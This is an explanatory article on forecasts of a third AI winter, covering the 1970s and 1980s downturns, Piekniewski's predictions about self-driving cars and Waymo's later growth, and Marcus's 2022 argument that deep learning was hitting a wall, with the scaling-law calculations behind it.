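# Predictions of a Third AI Winter, 2018–2025

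## What an AI winter is, and what happened in the two earlier ones

An AI winter is a period of years when interest in artificial intelligence and funding for it both fall sharply. Most accounts describe two, one beginning around 1974 and the other in the late 1980s. Between 2018 and 2025, several critics forecast a third. The best known are Filip Piekniewski, a computer-vision researcher, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist. Piekniewski wrote in 2018 that a winter was well on its way. Marcus argued in 2022 that the field's main method was hitting a wall, and he later predicted when a financial collapse would happen. Both drew on a story of the earlier winters that historians partly dispute.

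They doubted deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network consists of simple units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples, so nobody writes its rules by hand. Deep learning became the main method in AI after 2012, when AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, won a photograph-recognition contest by a wide margin. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are deep-learning systems that learn to predict what comes next in a text, and they build an answer piece by piece. Most use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. This design made it practical to train one network across many processors at once. After training a model to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions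 and work through problems.

Forecasts of a winter tend to treat three different events as one. In a technical stall, AI systems stop gaining new abilities or gain them much more slowly. In a commercial failure, the systems work to some extent but cost more than they earn or save. In a funding withdrawal, governments, companies or investors make large and lasting cuts to their spending on AI. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a technology can keep improving while the firms that sell it go broke. In *Implications for AI Research* (2026), the AI researcher Ted Senator describes a winter in which grants dry up, organizations abandon pilot projects, and researchers keep the term "AI" out of their proposals. These are signs of lost money and favor, and they can all appear while the technology is still improving.

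### The downturn of the 1970s

In the 1960s, AI research depended largely on American military money. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reportedly spent more on the field than the rest of the world, and most of that money went to MIT and Stanford. The agency required no competitive review or fixed deliverables, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), a column in Communications of the ACM. In Britain, a sizable grant from the Science Research Council helped found the AI department at Edinburgh, according to the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025).

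The researchers had promised a great deal. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved." But Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project and found that later writers often exaggerate the hype. The most sensational forecast, a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, and Minsky denied having made it. By 1972 expectations were already fairly sober. In a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists that year, 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42 percent thought it was more than 50 years off.

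Machine translation lost its funding first. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had supported it for about a decade, mainly in the hope of reading Russian documents. In 1964 their joint group appointed a committee, ALPAC (1966), which concluded that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect." It drew on tests in which readers of raw machine output in physics were 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Human editing narrowed the gap, but when the Georgetown University project tried it in 1962, after eight years of work, the result cost more than ordinary translation and took slightly longer.

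The committee also found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Even a much better machine would therefore have had trouble covering its cost, and ALPAC based its verdict on commercial grounds as much as technical ones.

The committee estimated that the federal government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects over ten years. John Hutchins, who reviewed the accounts in *ALPAC* (1996), thought $12–13 million was more accurate, because much of the military money had probably gone on computer equipment. After the report, American support for the work largely ended for about twenty years. Hutchins says the report gets too much of the blame. Georgetown had received no funding after 1963 and Harvard's project had ended in 1964, while a group at the University of Texas continued until 1975.

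Neural networks lost their backing soon afterwards. The best-known early one was Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a military-funded machine that passed the image from a 400-pixel camera through a single layer of 512 adjustable weights. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved that such one-layer networks cannot recognize certain patterns. The standard example is "exactly one of two inputs is on." A unit fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds some threshold *t*. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so *t* cannot be negative. It must fire when either input is on alone, so each weight must be greater than *t*. The two weights then add up to more than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, although it should not.

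Extra layers between input and output remove this limit, but researchers lacked a good way to train them. According to *Between the Booms*, a later column by Haigh, one became widely known only in 1986, through a paper in *Nature* by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. In the meantime, funding for neural networks had "dwindled to almost nothing," according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Deep learning descends from the work that the funders dropped, so a funding cut does not always mean that a technology lacks promise.

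In Britain, the Science Research Council asked an outsider, the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill, to review AI. In his report, which the council published in 1973 with replies from Stuart Sutherland and others, Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system, and category B was the "bridge" between them, chiefly the building of robots. He thought A and C had made respectable progress, though he called the results in speech recognition and machine translation very disappointing. He found little progress in B and no good reasons to fund it, and he argued that without B there was no unified field of AI to support. He also argued that AI programs face a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities to search grows so fast with the size of the problem that a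 faster computer barely helps.

Lighthill may not have been fully independent. Jon Agar examined Lighthill's papers in *What is science for?* (2020) and found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. Haigh goes further and writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify ending its support for Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. The government went on to end AI support at all but two universities, and British funders did not support AI substantially again until the Alvey program of the early 1980s.

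The causes and extent of the American cuts are less clear. In 1973 Congress barred DARPA (formerly ARPA) from funding research without a direct military purpose. Congress was uneasy after Vietnam about military influence over universities, and disappointment with AI had little to do with the decision. DARPA also cut back its work on speech recognition after a five-year program that many saw as a failure. Ron Ohlander, a DARPA official, said in 1984 that newer projects had displaced the speech work and that the bulk of the AI program had "stayed intact," though he was relying on what colleagues had told him.

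### The case against a first winter

Haigh concludes from this that the 1970s had no general AI winter. His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, after the five years when a winter should have been at its worst, it had 3,500, or one in eleven ACM members. The ACM itself grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the decade.

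Haigh argues that so many people remember a winter because the few famous laboratories that were hurt, which were used to getting large contracts through informal agreements, produced the people who gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field, called the years from 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and argued that the promise of applications kept overall funding up.

Haigh's figures count people and mentions, not money. A society's membership can grow while grants shrink, and an American society's membership is a poor guide to Britain, where the cut was deepest. But a winter in the full sense also requires interest to fall, and his figures are strong evidence that it didn't. The 1970s look like several separate funding withdrawals, in translation, neural networks and British universities, each with its own cause, which later writers treated as a single winter.

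### The boom and bust of the 1980s

The later downturn began with commercial products called expert systems, programs of hand-written rules that imitate a specialist's decisions. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, drafted rules, tested them on cases, and went back to the specialist whenever the program got a case wrong. The showpiece was XCON, also known as R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) to turn customers' orders for minicomputers into workable configurations. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* that the first release had 480 rules and that DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

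This time companies funded AI alongside governments. Senator cites estimates of about $1 billion of investment in 1985 alone, and according to the textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor behind the first expert systems and a cofounder of three companies, warned that the United States would lose computing to Japan as it had lost television manufacturing. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative followed in 1983. The agency promised Congress military applications, with a self-driving vehicle as a test case. It assumed that existing AI methods would be ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved.

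AI researchers were already nervous. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Drew McDermott of Yale chaired a panel whose transcript appeared as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues' *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985). He described a worst case for the next five years, though he did not think it likely: the DARPA program collapses because the vehicles fail to roll, the Japanese project makes no progress, every startup fails, the big companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter," by analogy with nuclear winter.

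Roger Schank, also of Yale, described how a winter could start. Large corporations, he said, were staffing AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. The groups would disappoint, and the companies' presidents would then complain to top officials at the Defense Department. John McDermott, XCON's designer, did not see why disappointment should lead to withdrawal, since customers whose hopes had been too high would become better informed. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University, who expected at most an "AI dusk," complained that people saw a few working systems and assumed that all it took was more of the same, such as 30,000 rules or 50,000 frames (a type of data structure). Ohlander, speaking for the funders, expected a shakeout among the companies but thought government funding would hold steady and probably grow.

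The bust came within about three years. Expert systems were brittle, meaning they gave unreliable answers at the edge of what their rules covered. They could not learn, so people had to keep revising the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few other companies could afford. The systems also often automated only a small part of a job. Senator points out that diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's working day.

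Lisp machines, by contrast, failed because general-purpose Unix workstations from Sun and Apollo overtook them. Two companies that came out of MIT sold Lisp machines, which were expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language of most AI research. The Unix workstations were much cheaper and had far more customers. An AI company that depended on Lisp machines could have failed even if its software was excellent.

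At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle. Haigh names disappointing projects and Reagan-era budget cuts among the causes, and DARPA's leaders moved their computing money toward high-performance numerical work. Good progress in speech recognition did not save the program. Ohlander had the best view of the government's plans but had been wrong about them. Haigh writes that the apocalypse arrived just as Drew McDermott had described it. That slightly overstates the match, because several of the leading expert-system firms struggled on for years. Carnegie Group was sold in 1998 and Inference Corporation in 1999.

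The second downturn does deserve to be called a winter. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak, reached its lowest point in about 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. Senator dates the end of the winter to the mid-1990s, while Haigh describes a two-decade slump. The decline also wasn't universal, as AI funding in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

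Technical progress continued in parts of the field through the 1980s and 1990s. In 1984 an IBM speech recognizer with a 5,000-word vocabulary needed a mainframe working overnight to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s ordinary home computers could transcribe continuous speech. In 1996 a neural network from Bell Labs went into commercial check-reading machines. Much of this work went by other names, such as pattern recognition or machine learning, partly because AI had come to mean hand-written rules.

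### How much two cases can carry

Forecasters of a third winter have only two earlier cases to reason from, which is too few to establish a frequency or typical length, and only the later one clearly meets the definition. The sample is also selected by outcome, because people tell these stories about booms that went bust. Haigh offers a comparison with relational databases, which began at about the same time in much the same way, with bold ideas of disputed practicality, laboratory prototypes and a crop of startups. They became standard in business and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. In 1980, someone judging the two technologies by the shape of the boom would have had trouble telling them apart.

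The sources of funding have changed too. In the 1970s a few officials could end a laboratory's work by cutting its funding, and even in the 1980s much of the boom depended on government programs. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh's comparison of the two eras, describes the older AI as government-funded and today's as investor-funded. Investors can withdraw as abruptly as governments, but for different reasons, and they are unlikely to do so because of a committee report.

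In both machine translation and expert systems, sponsors paid for the promise of something general, received something limited that cost too much to run or extend, and stopped paying. Running costs and customers' savings are therefore worth watching in any AI boom. This history is much weaker evidence about whether the technology will stall, because the methods behind today's systems kept improving through the one winter that historians agree on.

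## Piekniewski's 2018 forecast and the test of self-driving cars

Piekniewski (2018) argued in *AI winter is well on its way*, posted on his blog on May 28, that the optimistic account of deep learning was starting to fail, most visibly in self-driving cars. He granted that the field looked as healthy as ever from the outside, with more applicants than places at its main conference and Google's chief executive repeating that AI was bigger than electricity.

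### The signs in the May post

Some of Piekniewski's evidence concerned the mood in the field. He counted the tweets of Andrew Ng, who had led AI work at Google and Baidu, and found that they had dropped from 0.802 a day in 2016 to 0.263 in 2018. He thought papers were becoming less "revolutionary" and more "evolutionary," and that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had shown nothing breathtaking since its Go program AlphaGo Zero. Well-known researchers were visiting officials in Canada and France to secure grants, which suggested to him that the big companies were losing interest.

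The tweet count is weak evidence. The 2018 figure covers only about 38 tweets, through May 24, and Ng's rate had dipped to 0.320 in 2015, the year before he tweeted most. Ng was also busy starting companies, as Piekniewski wrote that October. The rest of Piekniewski's evidence is impression, as he acknowledged by calling it "just the body language."

Piekniewski had stronger evidence from self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them to report disengagements, which are times when a human has to take over. He wrote that, according to these reports, Nvidia's car could not go ten miles without one. Tesla had promised a coast-to-coast autonomous drive and missed the date. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and federal investigators found that its software had spent several seconds classifying what was in front of the car. Piekniewski thought the only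 sensible decision was to avoid hitting whatever was there.

He also saw a technical flaw in end-to-end learning, an approach promoted by Nvidia in which one network turns a camera image directly into a driving command. An image contains tens of thousands of numbers and a command only a few, so each example gives the network little guidance. The network can learn patterns that happen to go with the right answer in training but fail elsewhere. He proposed training a system to predict its whole visual input along with the action. Language models later gained much of their breadth from a similar approach, learning to predict each next word in a text. His criticism was reasonable, but it applied to only one way of training deep networks.

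### What the computing chart could show

The post's boldest argument was that a chart OpenAI had published that month, meant to show how well deep learning scales, "indicates the exact opposite." The chart plots the computing power used to train well-known AI systems against time, starting with AlexNet in 2012. Piekniewski argued that image-recognition networks had stopped improving by the time they used 100 times AlexNet's computing power. He added that the systems at the top of the chart mostly played games, where a simulator can produce endless training data, and that real-world problems offer no such supply. He concluded that nobody could train a network 1,000 times bigger than AlexNet and get something qualitatively better.

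The chart can't show either thing, because it plots computing power against time and doesn't measure how well the systems worked. Piekniewski judged that separately from results on ImageNet, the photograph collection behind AlexNet's victory. He said AlexNet had essentially solved ImageNet, but the right label was missing from its top five guesses about 15 percent of the time. By 2015 a much deeper network, ResNet, had cut that to under 4 percent. That left fewer than four percentage points to gain, however much computing power anyone added, so scores that level off there are poor evidence of what larger networks can do on harder tests.

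Piekniewski (2019) made a better version of the argument in *AI update, late 2019*, citing OpenAI's estimate that the computing power available to AI was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Since 2015 it had grown by a factor of some 10,000, while the best ImageNet accuracy had barely moved. This version was better because it included a measure of ability, though he admitted it was probably not the best one. But the two curves describe different systems. OpenAI was tracking the largest training runs of any kind, and by his own earlier account those were mostly for game-playing systems, so the extra computing power had not gone into classifying photographs.

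In the same post he dismissed GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, as a "gibberish manufacturing machine." Researchers soon measured steady gains in language models from scaling, which means adding parameters, data and computing power without changing the basic design.

### How the cars were supposed to bring on a winter

In a follow-up post in June 2018, Piekniewski argued that a winter would come if returns fell short of what investors expected, regardless of how much AI was earning at the time. Those expectations depended on how much they had invested, and he thought the money was concentrated in self-driving cars. The cars would be profitable only if they needed no human at all, and he considered them the least likely application to materialize.

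Piekniewski expected events to follow the order of a market crash. New investors would stay away, and early-stage funding would dry up. Existing investors would talk the technology up while quietly trying to sell. The winter would become official only when the buyers ran out, which made hype a "lagging indicator." He predicted that each death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI. He presumably didn't mean this literally, but it shows how closely he thought the rest of AI was tied to the cars.

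If hype lags behind events, neither a packed conference nor a quieter Andrew Ng was evidence of whether a winter was coming.

Piekniewski also used the stock market to justify his confidence. He wrote in May that an AI winter, like a stock market crash, is almost certain to happen at some point, though nobody can tell when. But people can be sure of another crash because there have been so many, while AI had been through at most two winters.

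Piekniewski (2018), in an October review titled *AI winter*, compared Andrej Karpathy's "software 2.0" to Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s. Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, was promoting the idea that people will train computers instead of programming them. The Japanese project's computers were supposed to program themselves from logical specifications. Piekniewski was "pretty certain" that software 2.0 would share the fate of the expert systems. The promises sound alike, but training replaces the constant rewriting of rules that had made expert systems so hard to maintain. A better parallel is that both kinds of system have trouble with cases nobody anticipated, and Piekniewski noted that Karpathy's own talk was full of such cases.

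Many people shared the worry. By October the original post had nearly 250,000 views, and Bloomberg, Forbes and Politico had covered it. François Chollet, who wrote the deep-learning library Keras, tweeted that progress was the slowest in five years even though about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014. Popular Science and, in January 2020, the BBC also discussed the possibility of another winter.

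The Batch, Andrew Ng's newsletter, replied that AI was already earning revenue. Piekniewski had addressed this point in June 2018, acknowledging that AI had real applications, chiefly image search and speech recognition, but arguing that they did not show whether investors would get what they expected. The 1980s support his argument, since DEC's expert systems saved the company money and the winter came anyway. But Google and Facebook could fund AI research from advertising profits, so the field depended less on outside investors than the Lisp-machine companies had.

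### His own reviews

Piekniewski at first reviewed his claims roughly every six months. In his October 2018 review, he wrote that Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that requires long exploration, remained unsolved. On November 1 he added a note that OpenAI had beaten it. He didn't much care about games. He thought the only problem in AI worth solving was Moravec's paradox, the observation that seeing and moving, which people find easy, are harder for machines than chess or algebra. That view helps explain why he treated driving as the test of the whole field.

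The bust Piekniewski predicted did not come when he expected. Piekniewski (2019) wrote in *AI circus, mid 2019 update* that "the AI bubble is bursting." Piekniewski (2020), in *DeflAition*, expected the pandemic's economic downturn to have a huge impact on AI. Eighteen months before ChatGPT appeared, Piekniewski (2021) admitted in *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality* that the bust had taken longer than he anticipated, but he remained "pretty convinced" that the end of the self-driving dream would finish off the enthusiasm for deep learning.

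Piekniewski was not hostile to AI as such. By then he was working on automated checkout at Accel Robotics, and he expected AI to replace cashiers before it replaced drivers.

Piekniewski was still tracking failures among self-driving car companies after ChatGPT's release. In an October 2023 post, *I lost my license*, Marcus relayed Piekniewski's tally of the results of about $100 billion in investment: six companies had gone out of business, three were struggling, and Tesla, Waymo and Aurora were among the few left. According to Marcus, Piekniewski was close to declaring the whole effort over. Marcus himself thought reliable driverless cars would come eventually, but only with a much smarter kind of AI.

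### What happened to the cars

For about five years the industry went much as Piekniewski had predicted. Apple bought the startup Drive.ai in 2019, reportedly days before its cash ran out. Uber paid Aurora to take its self-driving unit, Lyft sold its own to Toyota, and Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, bought Voyage. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, shut down in October 2022. Romero (2022), in *What You May Have Missed #6*, attributed the closure at least partly to the difficulty of finding new investors. That same month Fortune published *A long cold winter is here for self driving cars* (2022). A year later California revoked Cruise's license to run cars without a safety driver, after one of its cars dragged a woman along a street. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024.

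His only forecast with specific dates, made in late 2019, also held up at first. Elon Musk was promising a million self-driving Teslas by 2020. Piekniewski predicted zero fully autonomous Teslas that year and most likely none until at least the end of 2023. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2023) wrote that the number of Tesla robotaxis was "still solidly zero," and in October 2023 Marcus knew of no Tesla being tested without a human in the loop.

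In 2018 Piekniewski also expected no really usable self-driving car before 2025, and then only if someone made a scientific breakthrough. Without one, he thought self-driving cars would probably remain unachievable for decades, except perhaps for slow local services in places such as a university campus. In 2021 he added that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was in no position to expand beyond a few suburbs.

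Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 American cities by late October 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 357,000 a week and 50 percent more than a year earlier, according to state regulator figures reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In October it opened its service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). In 2018, Piekniewski had described Waymo's driverless tests as confined to a quiet part of Phoenix with a 25-mph limit. The cars now use freeways, although Waymo suspended freeway driving for more than two months in 2026, and California has approved a gradual expansion across 18 counties. This is far more than a campus shuttle, but the cars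 still keep to mapped areas, so Piekniewski could say that his exception for local services covers them.

His economic objection has held up better. He wrote in June 2018 that Waymo could put even a million remotely monitored cars on the road, but only "at a massive loss." The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, but it also includes other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unknown. In California, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles that quarter had no rider aboard, and remote staff helped a car about four times per 100 rides, or roughly once every 200 miles. That rate is not quite comparable to Nvidia's ten miles in the earlier reports, where a person in the car took over. Piekniewski had also scoffed at Waymo's plan to buy up to 60,000 vans. Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, a fifteenth of that number, and planned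 to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026).

Despite these losses, investors put $16 billion into Waymo in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, and lenders added $5 billion in October. Waymo is entering new cities so quickly that it would probably lose money even if its established ones were profitable, and Alphabet's accounts don't show whether they are.

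### Whether the delay cut funding for deep learning

Piekniewski's predicted winter depended on the trouble with self-driving cars spreading to the rest of AI, which didn't happen. Investors were abandoning self-driving car companies while enthusiasm for deep learning grew. In his late 2019 review, Piekniewski reported that Morgan Stanley had cut its valuation of Waymo by 40 percent, and that Microsoft had promised OpenAI $1 billion, much of which, according to rumor, would return to Microsoft as computing fees. Fortune's article on the self-driving winter came out the month before ChatGPT. When Cruise lost its license a year later, Marcus complained that "LLM euphoria" was starving other research of money.

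Deep learning might have attracted even more money if self-driving cars had arrived on time, but that effect would be much smaller than the one Piekniewski predicted. Investors seem to have treated driving as one application among several, and a new one came along that could tolerate mistakes. A person can check a chatbot's draft and throw it away before it does any harm, which isn't possible when a car hits someone. Piekniewski showed that he understood this difference in 2021, when he argued that automated checkout was a realistic business because it carried none of the liability of driving, but he did not apply this reasoning to language models.

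### Judging a forecast without a date

In his May 2018 post, Piekniewski wrote that he had no idea how deep the winter would be. He also gave no year for it, only "perhaps sooner rather than later," so a defender of the forecast can always say that the winter has not come yet.

One way to test the forecast is to assign it a time frame. If it meant an even chance of a winter starting in any three-year period, the chance of no winter in the eight and a half years to December 2026 would be 0.5 raised to the power 8.5/3, or about 14 percent. If it meant an even chance per decade, the figure would be about 55 percent. The absence of a winter therefore counts heavily against a forecast of one within a few years, but hardly at all against a forecast of one within a generation. Piekniewski wrote in 2021 that the bust was already taking longer than he had expected, so the shorter time frame seems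 closer to what he meant.

On January 1, 2018, nearly five months before Piekniewski's post, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is the seventh of these reviews. In it, he marks his predictions as right, too optimistic or too pessimistic, which shows the direction of his errors. Piekniewski's reviews were frank, but his forecast had no deadline, so he could only conclude that the winter was still coming.

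The cause of a winter matters as well as its date. If AI funding collapsed in 2027 because data center operators could not repay their loans, the title of the 2018 post would come true for a reason unrelated to self-driving cars. The collapse would still fit Piekniewski's more general claim that a winter follows when returns fall short of what investors expected. That claim never depended on cars, and it applies more strongly the more money companies invest.

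## Marcus's 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall

Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus on March 10, 2022, almost nine months before ChatGPT appeared. He did not forecast an AI winter, and the closest he came was a remark that tens of billions of dollars could go to waste if scaling did not produce safe self-driving cars. At the end he wrote that he felt some optimism about AI for the first time in 40 years.

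Piekniewski had cited past booms that ended in busts, while Marcus cited a good method that its rivals had dismissed too early. In his account, believers in hand-written symbols dismissed neural networks around the time of *Perceptrons*, and Geoffrey Hinton and other deep-learning researchers were now making the same mistake about symbols. But the recovery of neural networks can't show that symbols will recover too, because some methods are abandoned for good reason.

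### The argument for hybrids

Marcus wanted hybrid AI, also called neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A symbolic program can apply a rule such as *x* = *y* + 2 to any value of *y*, but Marcus has long argued that a neural network is reliable only near its training examples. In Hoffmann's interview *Not on the Best Path*, Marcus described a test he had reported in 1998. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers. They could copy some new even numbers but systematically failed on odd ones. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the training had never required a final 1.

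In the essay he gave four reasons to combine the two methods. First, much human knowledge exists mainly in symbolic form, and he thought it foolish to make a system relearn all of it. Second, deep learning still struggled with arithmetic. Third, symbols were better for complex reasoning and made systems easier to verify formally. Fourth, nobody could see why a neural network gave a particular answer.

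Many researchers expected larger models to overcome such weaknesses. Marcus replied that these researchers had measured how well models predict words, which is not the same as comprehension. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink the mixture, then added, "You are now dead." Marcus also argued that scaling laws, like Moore's law for computer chips, are observations that might not hold forever, and that the field was perhaps already near diminishing returns.

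### The evidence he cited

DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) compares Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, with models of up to 7.1 billion parameters trained on the same text. Gopher did worse than smaller models on some tasks, including high-school mathematics, and the researchers thought that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. Both points support Marcus, but Gopher improved on all but 16 of 152 tasks, and on 79 of them the relative gain was more than 25 percent. Marcus listed truthfulness among the measures on which scaling was faltering, yet Gopher's results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, improved with size. The gains in common sense were modest largely because the smaller models already did fairly well.

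His other main source fits his argument better. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's chatbot models, which ranged from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters. Larger models gave more sensible and interesting replies, but size improved safety and groundedness (the share of factual replies that authoritative sources support) much less. Both improved significantly once the researchers trained the model on human ratings and let it consult a search system, a calculator and a translator. Size alone was therefore not enough, but the researchers made these gains by adding to a large neural network rather than replacing it.

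Marcus's most striking example was a contest in NetHack, a 1987 computer game that generates a new dungeon every time. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, reported that the best symbolic program had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry. Marcus suspected that winning took a reasonably deep understanding of the objects in the game and how they relate. The organizers' explanation was that the programmers had written their own knowledge of the game into the code, such as which corpses are safe to eat, and that nobody had a good way to give that knowledge to a network that learns by trial and error.

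The contest complicates the case for hybrids, because the best neural entry was a hybrid and lost to three purely symbolic programs. It used hand-written rules to decide what to do and a trained network to fight. The winning program also played poorly, scoring only just above a beginner, while people who complete the game average nearly 7 million points. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) later trained better networks on games that the winning program had played, but making the networks larger did not close the gap. This was a failure of scaling, though in networks trained to play one game rather than in language models.

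### What the scaling law predicts

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the trend that Marcus doubted. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded each one's loss, or prediction error. To compute it, they took the probability that the model had given to each piece of text that actually came next, took the negative logarithm, and averaged the results. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 100 percent would have a loss of zero. When data and training time were not the limit, the loss *L* depended on the number of parameters *N*:

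*L* = (*N*₀ / *N*)^0.076

Here *N*₀ is a constant, about 88 trillion. Making a model ten times larger multiplies its loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a drop of about 16 percent. By this formula, a model with 1.5 billion parameters has a loss of about 2.30, which means it typically gives the right piece of text a probability of 10 percent. With 15 billion parameters, the loss is about 1.93 and the probability 14 percent. Halving the loss through size alone would take a model about 9,000 times larger. The researchers found similar laws for data and computing power. Ten times more data cuts the loss by about 20 percent when data is the limit, and ten times more computing power, spent in the best way, cuts it by about 11 percent.

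This formula doesn't settle the argument for either side. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the law as one of diminishing returns, since each doubling of size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent. But that was already true of the smallest models on the curve, so it isn't evidence that a wall is near. Supporters of scaling can point out that the trend held over several orders of magnitude, but Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it must flatten eventually, and they did not know where.

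The loss also does not show what a model can do. Gopher identified figures of speech correctly 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 16.8 percent for the 7.1-billion-parameter model, but it did worse at high-school mathematics. The formula covers only training to predict text, while much of the progress since 2024 has come from what developers do after that training.

### The replies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded a month after the essay with "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joked that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. Neither remark answered Marcus's argument. He quoted both in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025).

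LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning gave a proper answer that summer in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, which argued that critics had repeatedly mistaken hurdles for walls. Neural networks could not solve certain problems until researchers learned to train several layers, and they needed too many hand-labeled examples until models learned from raw text. Browning and LeCun thought networks could also learn to manipulate symbols without engineers building the ability in. But they agreed with Marcus that "you can't build human-like intelligence just by scaling up."

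In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus replied that past success is weak evidence of future success, since start-up valuations also rise for a time and then stop. He argued that deep learning alone was the wrong tool for certain jobs, such as reasoning and working out how the parts of a sentence combine, and denied having said that progress would end.

His essay can therefore be read as claiming either that deep learning was about to stall or that scaling alone would not lead to general intelligence, however much deep learning improved in other ways. Marcus insists on the second reading, and most of the text supports him. In his March 2024 review of the essay, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" and said he would soften the title only slightly. But the title does suggest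 a stall, and he has sometimes gone further, writing in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024) that generative AI "will soon flame out."

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a year after the essay. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Gopher had scored 60 percent. In September 2021, forecasters had on average expected the best score to reach 63.4 percent by June 2023. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, according to OpenAI's technical report, close to the 89.8 percent estimated for human experts. Progress had not stalled, but OpenAI did not disclose the model's size and had also trained it on human feedback, so the result doesn't show how much scaling alone had achieved.

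The view that deep learning had stalled looked more plausible in November 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen said that companies were still adding processors at the same rate without getting the same improvements. The Information, a technology publication, reported that gains were slowing in Orion, OpenAI's next model. Marcus, in *CONFIRMED*, treated this as proof that language models had reached diminishing returns. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said soon afterwards that scaling laws "are not physical laws," much as Marcus had written in 2022. An investor's remark and a report about an unreleased model are weak evidence, but Andreessen and Nadella had strong financial reasons to say the opposite. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and said it would be the company's last model that did not reason before answering.

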